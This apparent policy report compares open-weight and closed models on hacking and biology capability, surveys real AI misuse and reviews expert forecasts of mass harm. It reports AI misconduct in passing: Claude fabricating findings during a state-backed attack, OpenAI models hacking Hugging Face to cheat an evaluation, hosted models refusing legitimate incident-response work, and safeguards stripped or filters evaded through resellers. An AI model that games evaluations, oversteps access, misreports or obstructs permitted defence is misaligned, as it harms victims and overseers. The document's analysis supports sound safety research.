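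Other tests require the model to act. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and must work out for itself how to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators count the steps it completes and usually average the count over ten attempts. If a model stalls, they can't always tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

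The network test is much closer than the virology questions to the harm it represents. To complete it, a model must do many of the things it would do in a real attack, whereas it can answer a virology question without doing any laboratory work.

A model can also score low because it refused to answer. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests for this reason, but after further training it outscored the human experts. Safeguards on released weights have proved cheap to remove, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judge in *International AI Safety Report* that the techniques for protecting open-weight models are still immature. An open-weight model's score is therefore more informative when it is measured without refusals.

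### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's test before the August 2025 release tried to estimate that score. The company played the role of an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

On four of OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed model, by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model at the time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" danger level in biology or hacking.

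The one-point lead on tacit knowledge seems to conflict with *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3 on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The two figures may be for different versions of gpt-oss, since OpenAI tested it before and after the extra training, and both gaps are too small to matter. On this skill, a model anyone could download was about level with a closed model released less than four months earlier.

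However, o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable system. The company was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The comparison therefore shows that gpt-oss was close to a model below that level, but not how far it was from the best closed system.

OpenAI also looked at marginal risk and found that, on most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. It did not give those other models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Correcting for that would raise the estimated danger of the models already in circulation, and so lower the estimate of how much risk the release of gpt-oss added.

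### Biology tests of newer models

Evidence on the biology skills of 2026 models is less detailed. RAND tested a few open-weight models, and Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, described their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most capable ones available. This description is loose, and the tests might make models look more alike than they are. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, found that many test tasks in this field no longer provide useful information and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. Two models that both answer all the easy questions can have similar total scores even when one is much better at the hard ones.

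The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of them. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, so the comparison between Claude and GLM-5.2 is incomplete.

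A downloadable model can be close to the frontier and still be below a danger level if the frontier is below it too. In August 2026, Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). But the frontier is advancing. The altered gpt-oss could not match experts at debugging protocols in August 2025, whereas AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes leading models as better than PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. The two organizations used different tests, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

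Open-weight models also tend to refuse harmful requests less often than the most cautious closed models. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all questions on dangerous biological topics, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Reflection AI's Beam, an American open-weight model from November 2026, refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests in the company's own tests. Those tests covered many kinds of harm, so the figure isn't directly comparable with SecureBio's. More refusals might still deter casual users who run the model as released.

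### Hacking tests of Chinese models

For hacking, government evaluators have measured the gap more precisely. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a technically trained beginner could solve to ones that usually need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

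The open models did less well on simulated networks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when new. AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

AISI tested only hacking and warns that its figure can't support conclusions about other capabilities. One reason to take the warning seriously is that developers work hard to make models good at programming, which probably also improves their hacking but might do little for their knowledge of virology.

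*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports AISI's result on short tasks. It too found the model's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. Across a wider range of subjects, it placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times out of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

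The institutes also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent on the same test earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points means little. More importantly, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so for about half of the flaws.

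A large gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean a long lag. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. Kimi K3 came out three months later and did not match the leaders, as expected if open models lag by four to seven months. AISI based that figure on how quickly open models caught up with earlier systems, and it says it cannot predict whether they will match these larger jumps as quickly.

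### The overall lag

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson used this index to estimate that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they found the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than it. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

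That is a generous standard, and it favours models with uncertain scores. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter standard. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

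| What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Approximate lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard | Epoch AI |
| General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
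| Hacking and biology | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" | The Next Web |

The lag also varies among harmless skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking, but the lag on Epoch's index has grown slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

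Contamination could make the lag look shorter than it is. If the questions in a test, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, the model can score well by reproducing memorised answers. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 on a public set of programming problems and a private set of its own. GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind on the public problems (75.3 per cent against 81.0) but 36 points behind on the private ones (41.7 against 78.0). Contamination may not explain all of the wider gap on the private problems, because they test a different programming task and might be harder for GLM-5.2.

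The forum post *How far behind are open models* found a similar pattern across more tests, with public tests underestimating the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's average, four months would become nearly eight. The post also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because evaluators sometimes run open models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and a poor set-up there can lower the scores. Another limitation of Epoch's method is that leading companies don't always release their best models, which would make the true gap longer.

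Reflection AI's Beam does not seem to have closed the gap. The company calls it competitive with GLM-5.2, which was already five months old, and claims to have advanced the Western open-weight frontier rather than the world's.

AISI regards the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. A lag of four to seven months is long enough to fix many software flaws but too short to prepare most defences against a new disease.

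### From a score to an attack

Even an accurate score leaves much of an attack untested. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on the long path to a biological attack. Researchers can test parts of that path, but she says testing all of it is very hard. The human trials cover a little more of the path than an exam does.

The network test also leaves out obstacles that real attackers could face. The Last Ones has a deliberately planted attack route, no defenders, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the successful run therefore doesn't show how reliably the model could attack real companies. Without alarms, a failed attempt has almost no consequences. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of working, ten independent attempts would give about a 65 per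 cent chance of at least one success. In a real network, an early failure might alert the defenders and spoil later attempts.

Hardware is another obstacle, at least for people who want to run the largest models themselves. Beam has 501 billion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each. That is more than three of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips can hold. The model uses only 23 billion of them at a time, which reduces the computing needed for each word but not the memory needed to store the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with chips of this class and checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published results. An amateur could easily make configuration mistakes that such a check would catch.

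Renting access to a model that someone else hosts is far easier than running one privately, and often cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models it tested. But the company hosting the model could monitor its customers or cut them off. Smaller models, which are easier to run privately, will probably reach the same level of capability later.

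Tests can also miss a model's abilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their full abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state to develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, people could download a model similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, though it was not necessarily as capable in biology.

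OpenAI's attempt to estimate the worst case for gpt-oss was unusually thorough. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all the evaluation practices the paper proposed, and most followed none.

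## Reported misuse of deployed AI, and its use in defence

The evidence on who tries to do harm with AI models, and how far they succeed, comes from reports of real misuse. Most of these reports come from police, journalists, organizations that track extremism and companies that host models. Capability tests can't provide this evidence because they measure only what a model can do for an evaluator.

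### Hacking campaigns

In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was the first large cyberattack that AI carried out mostly without human intervention. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

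Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical evidence that would let outsiders test the attribution. A state-backed group could presumably have hacked some of these targets anyway, so the case is weaker evidence that AI creates new attackers than that it helps skilled ones do more.

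Later cases provide more evidence about new attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Criminals with suspected ties to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. A Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government. Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators. That is an informed judgement, but there was no control group, and the company chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

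The harm in these cases was stolen data, extortion and espionage. Anthropic doesn't report any deaths from them.

### Biological research through Claude

The 2026 report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind. It does not name the countries or institutions, and it writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

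In May 2026, one of Anthropic's safety filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how well the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Their request came through a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later modified the service to send biology questions to more permissive models.

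Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited this person to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave mainly clerical help with analysis and study design. In a third case, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses suppress immune defences. The filter allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The last two researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, mostly for what they said were medical purposes, and the filters hardly interfered.

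Press coverage made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. The Fox Business headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* is accurate for the chikungunya request, but in the toxin cases Anthropic banned the accounts only after Claude had given substantial help. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, but the users in those cases were experts working on new compounds.

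Anthropic doesn't report a weapon, a release or an illness in any of the five cases. It was suspicious partly because the users disguised their locations and, in one toxin case, told Claude to keep descriptions of the proteins vague. Hiding a location is weak evidence of bad intent, because scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude have to do it to use the model at all. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

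The cases are better evidence about evasion. Skilled researchers with state backing kept returning to these models after being banned, and a filter that looks only at a request's text often can't tell a medical project from a military one. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted. The cases provide very little evidence about novices or lone attackers, because all five involved working scientists.

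### Attacks that killed people

People have also consulted AI before deadly attacks with guns and explosives rather than pathogens. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organization that works with the United Nations, counts more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. It links them to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools.

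The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, is among the best documented cases. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home and then six people at a school. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on her chat history, which includes repeated conversations over the preceding eight months about building and using firearms, with practical advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned one of her accounts in June 2025 but didn't tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police had identified her.

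These records show that she sought help and got some, but not that she would have failed without it. School shootings on this scale happened long before chatbots existed.

The same uncertainty applies to the bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack. The group's engineer also used YouTube, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, an account of evidence to the British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. If ChatGPT and YouTube provided the same information, removing either one might have made little difference.

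Many other reports concern plots and injuries. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*). In West Africa, former members of Boko Haram and a rival Islamic State group told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich that they had used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek for instructions and guidance. ADF Magazine quotes one as saying, "We used it a lot." Both groups were killing people well before they had chatbots, so it's hard to say how many deaths the advice added. The Decoder reports that researchers think chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to find.

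Chatbots are now so common that some attackers would have used one even if it had been no help. Suppose 1,000 people commit violent attacks in a year and one in ten uses a chatbot to plan most things. Investigators could find that about 100 attackers had used AI in their planning, even if it didn't change the outcome of any attack. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the Southport inquiry that he wasn't surprised by the number of cases involving ChatGPT, since it is by far the most widely used chatbot.

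### Misuse of downloaded models

In every deadly attack described above where investigators named a chatbot, it was ChatGPT, a hosted service. Juelich's interviewees also named DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, but the company also runs a free chatbot, and militants looking for quick answers probably used that.

Two of the clearest first-hand reports of harmful work with locally run models come from Anthropic, which saw the work because the same people were also using Claude. Both cases involved state projects. In one, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on a local model, probably an open-weight one, so banning the consultant ended Claude's role in the design work but did not stop the surveillance. In the other, a Chinese military researcher connected a self-hosted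 model to software for choosing air-defence targets, with a default scenario set in Taiwan.

Most public evidence on private misuse concerns the supply of models with their safeguards removed. Tech Against Terrorism found nearly 30,000 free copies of such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It traced one to a self-described National Socialist who ran it as a paid chatbot. According to HeadTopics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk*, people now strip the safeguards from the newest models within three days of release, down from more than three weeks in 2024. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face replied that open-weight models have many legitimate research uses and that developers should do more to keep terrorist material out of training data.

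We can't tell from the thirty thousand copies how many people use them, or for what. Tech Against Terrorism itself doesn't want a ban on open models and would rather see measures that address how websites distribute them and how evaluators test them.

Its tests also had mixed results for hosted models. In one, ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80 per cent. In another, covering 162 models, the most popular closed models consistently refused requests about weapons and attack planning, while modified open models refused far less often. Given the first result, it is hard to assume that a hosted model will refuse to help an attacker.

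### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, an AI system attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, reaching some internal datasets and stealing credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models on the company's site.

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the attacker had done. Its staff first tried leading hosted models, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says this would usually take days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the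 company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, in which the company says GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code.

Speed mattered because the company had to learn which credentials to revoke. Using the open model also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside Hugging Face's systems. That benefit would remain even if a hosted provider relaxed its filters for verified investigators.

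Hugging Face did not know at first whether the attacker was using an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had broken in while looking for secret information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. The attack therefore came from closed models under their developer's control, while an open model helped to investigate it.

This is strong evidence that filters on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defence, and that defenders can use an open model instead. It's much weaker evidence about the overall balance between attack and defence, since GLM-5.2 would help an attacker just as readily. Hugging Face also has unusual expertise and hardware, and a business built on open models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, and writes that this "is not an argument against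 safety measures on hosted models".

Closed models help defenders too, at least when the defender controls the filters. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002's campaign. By contrast, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks claimed in a social media post that the open-weight Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to handle. A claim in a social media post deserves less weight than Hugging Face's detailed account.

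### The observation problem

A host can examine its customers' activity, but nobody routinely sees what people do with a downloaded model, so a count of the incidents above cannot show that hosted models are more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a hosted model and another 1,000 misuse a downloaded one. If the host detects 20 per cent of the first group and the police happen to find 1 per cent of the second, the public record will contain 200 cases involving the hosted model and 10 involving the downloaded one, although misuse was equally common.

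The amount of misuse a host reports also depends on how hard it looks for it. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. A company that investigated less would have banned fewer accounts and looked safer. OpenAI sent police more than 200 referrals about credible and imminent attack planning in the third quarter of 2026, after criticism of its silence over Tumbler Ridge. A rise in referrals could therefore reflect a lower threshold for contacting police as well as more attack planning.

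Even a company that hosts a model sees only some of the misuse. OpenAI missed Van Rootselaar's second account, and the chikungunya researchers' reseller used a service that kept no record of conversations. Bans can also move misuse to places the host can't see. Once that reseller sent its biology questions to other models, a drop in suspicious requests to Claude would have looked like success to Anthropic, regardless of what the researchers were doing with those other models.

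Victims may not be able to identify the model used against them. Hugging Face recorded thousands of the attacker's actions and still couldn't tell what kind of model was behind them. Evidence from seized computers, or interviews like Juelich's, could give a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a provider's monitoring. For that, investigators would need to check for local models as routinely as for ChatGPT accounts.

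### Intent, harm and the absence of a mass-casualty attack

Case reports give their strongest evidence about intent, because chat histories can record what people wanted in their own words. The reports leave little doubt that some people planning to kill will ask AI for help. But the known killers asked about guns and explosives, and the people working on dangerous viruses were scientists whom Anthropic doesn't accuse of wanting to hurt anyone. None of these cases involves both a demonstrated wish for mass death and serious progress towards a biological weapon.

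The figure of 70 deaths is a poor estimate of the harm AI has caused. It is too high if most of the attackers would have killed as many people anyway, and too low if investigators have missed cases, particularly those involving local models. Nobody has published an estimate that corrects for both.

No known AI-assisted attack has come close to the scale that Joy and Bostrom feared. That is reassuring about the present, but, as with the historical record, a period without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a rare one. This period is also very short, only a few months for open-weight models near the 2026 frontier, such as GLM-5.2.

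## What experts forecast about mass harm from wide access

Because the record of misuse is so short, several groups have asked experts to estimate the danger directly. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but experts can consider all the factors together, including motives and public-health defences, which no laboratory trial or model test covers.

### Epidemics caused by people

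The most useful study for this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

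Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again, assuming various levels of AI capability and various responses from governments and companies.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
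| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with restricted models and DNA-synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers on the effect of AI capabilities. Over a decade, a constant yearly risk of 0.3 per cent would mean about a 3 per cent chance of at least one such epidemic, and a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent would mean about a 14 per cent chance.

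The last row, which is the most relevant to open access, describes a scenario in which the law requires frontier models to be closed, companies protect them against prompts that get around refusals, and major economies make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Together these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of key findings includes the protections and the screening but omits the closed-weight requirement.

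The 0.4 per cent figure also doesn't isolate the effect of closing the models. Screening would hinder people using downloaded models as well as hosted ones, so it might account for most of the fall. In that case, a government could leave models open and still get much of the protection.

In the two middle rows, the median estimate is lower for a world in which half of all non-experts can make live influenza than for one in which AI does well on a written exam, even though the first sounds much more dangerous. The gap may be noise, since the panel was small. Experts may also have read the exam result as a sign that AI had become capable in many other ways. Either way, the estimates are too rough to support fine comparisons.

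### After models passed the test

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This doesn't necessarily mean the yearly risk is now 1.5 per cent, because people making a conditional forecast can treat an event as a sign of danger without thinking it causes the danger.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 per cent chance of very fast AI progress, and puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.5 per cent with such progress and about 0.17 per cent without it. The overall forecast is then about 0.3 per cent a year. If only very fast progress would produce the high exam score, the forecast conditional on that score is 1.5 per cent, even if the skill the exam measures adds nothing to the danger. If the score then arrives without the other advances, the forecaster should not raise the estimate all the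 way to 1.5 per cent.

In a later survey by the same institute, Parry and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the large laboratory trial came out. By then o3 had already matched the virologists on the exam, but the median forecast for a large outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The two surveys are only partly comparable, because the later one questioned a different group and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. It is still decent evidence that forecasters in practice don't think the exam result multiplied the risk by five.

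The later survey defined "human-caused" to include laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. Part of the 0.3 per cent therefore comes from accidents, which restricting access to AI might do little to prevent.

Sixty-five of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning that AI had given novices no clear advantage in the trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. Their median would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore only roughly double the estimated risk. This makes sense if novices face many other obstacles, or if much of the risk comes from accidents and trained people.

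Experts underestimated how soon models would answer hard virology questions, but overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. The median virologist expected 40 per cent of the beginners with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16 per cent, but only 5 per cent did. Just 17 virologists made forecasts, so the difference between their forecasts and the superforecasters' could be due to chance. Still, both groups' forecasts were too high, which is a good reason not to raise forecasts of harm merely because forecasts of capability were too low.

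Nobody has yet been able to score the harm forecasts themselves. Someone who puts the risk for 2028 at 0.3 per cent and someone who puts it at 1.5 per cent both expect the harm not to happen, so a single year without it would do little to show which estimate is better.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. In the later survey's first round, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second round, which Parry and colleagues describe as growing consensus. However, forecasters had by then seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so their estimates may have converged without becoming more accurate.

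### The survey of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers. Researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 specialists. The specialists came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

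The category closest to misuse covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. On average, the experts gave it a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were (95 per cent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5). The estimate fell to 12 per cent if organizations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The estimates for a separate category, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, were almost the same (21.5 and 12 per cent).

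An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, or 10 to 100 times the financial threshold. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack that killed few people could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe.

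Press coverage tended to omit this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will either become dangerously capable with weapons or do harm "that could kill millions". The study did not separate deaths from the other routes to catastrophe, so it gives no probability for a million deaths.

A 21 per cent chance over five years is about 4.6 per cent a year, about 15 times the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3 per cent a year for a large epidemic. Much of the gap is probably due to the broader definition used in the 21 per cent forecast, which includes hacking and autonomous weapons as well as pathogens, and attacks by states as well as by individuals.

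The researchers reported means whereas the institute reported medians, which may explain some of the remaining difference. If eight of ten experts say 5 per cent and two say 85 per cent, the mean is 21 per cent but the median is 5 per cent. The five-level severity scale may also have encouraged people to put some probability on every level. Even with mitigation, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

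Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarize expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warn against treating the figures as the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens, because they did not ask the experts about that. Forecasting tournaments have given far lower estimates, from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths.

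The main limitation for the argument about open access is that the mitigation scenario did not specify any policies. One expert may have imagined limits on open-weight models and another better hospital security. The fall from 21 to 12 per cent suggests that experts think the risk can be reduced, but it doesn't show what effect restricting access would have.

### Who answers, and what nobody asks

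People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, or volunteer for a long survey about AI risks, probably worry more than their colleagues do. They may also know more, so their concern isn't necessarily a bias. Superforecasters in the 2025 epidemic study gave similar answers, which is some reassurance because the institute invited them for their forecasting records, not their interest in biology. The surveys also share authors with the advocacy that cites them. Stephen Casper, for example, is a listed author of both the 24-risk study and the Belfer Center's work on terrorism. Many of the 24-risk study's authors also served on its panel.

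*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the central difficulty in estimating catastrophic harm from AI is that analysts can't list all the events that might cause it. A survey about epidemics, however large its panel, gives no estimate for an attack that its designers never thought of, so adding up the estimates for known dangers could leave out a large part of the total. It could just as easily give false precision to dangers that people can picture vividly but that will never occur.

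Forecasts about hacking have become outdated especially quickly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* includes a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer on its own. States have carried out the recent major worm attacks, and according to the paper, many other actors are likely to follow if AI lowers the skill required. But the survey took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, one of the models behind the sharp rise in hacking ability in 2026, so respondents were judging weaker tools.

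### The Belfer Center's predictions

The Belfer Center's pre-mortem of October 2026 examines how a disaster would come about, while the surveys ask how likely one is. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work backwards to the causes. Casper and his co-authors apply the method to the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible, whether by hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. They finish with nine falsifiable predictions about such an attack and two hypothetical scenarios.

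In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper says he expects the attackers in a major attack to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from laws on frontier AI. He thinks a full set of safeguards makes consistent misuse of a closed model very difficult, whereas removing an open model's refusals costs at most a few thousand dollars.

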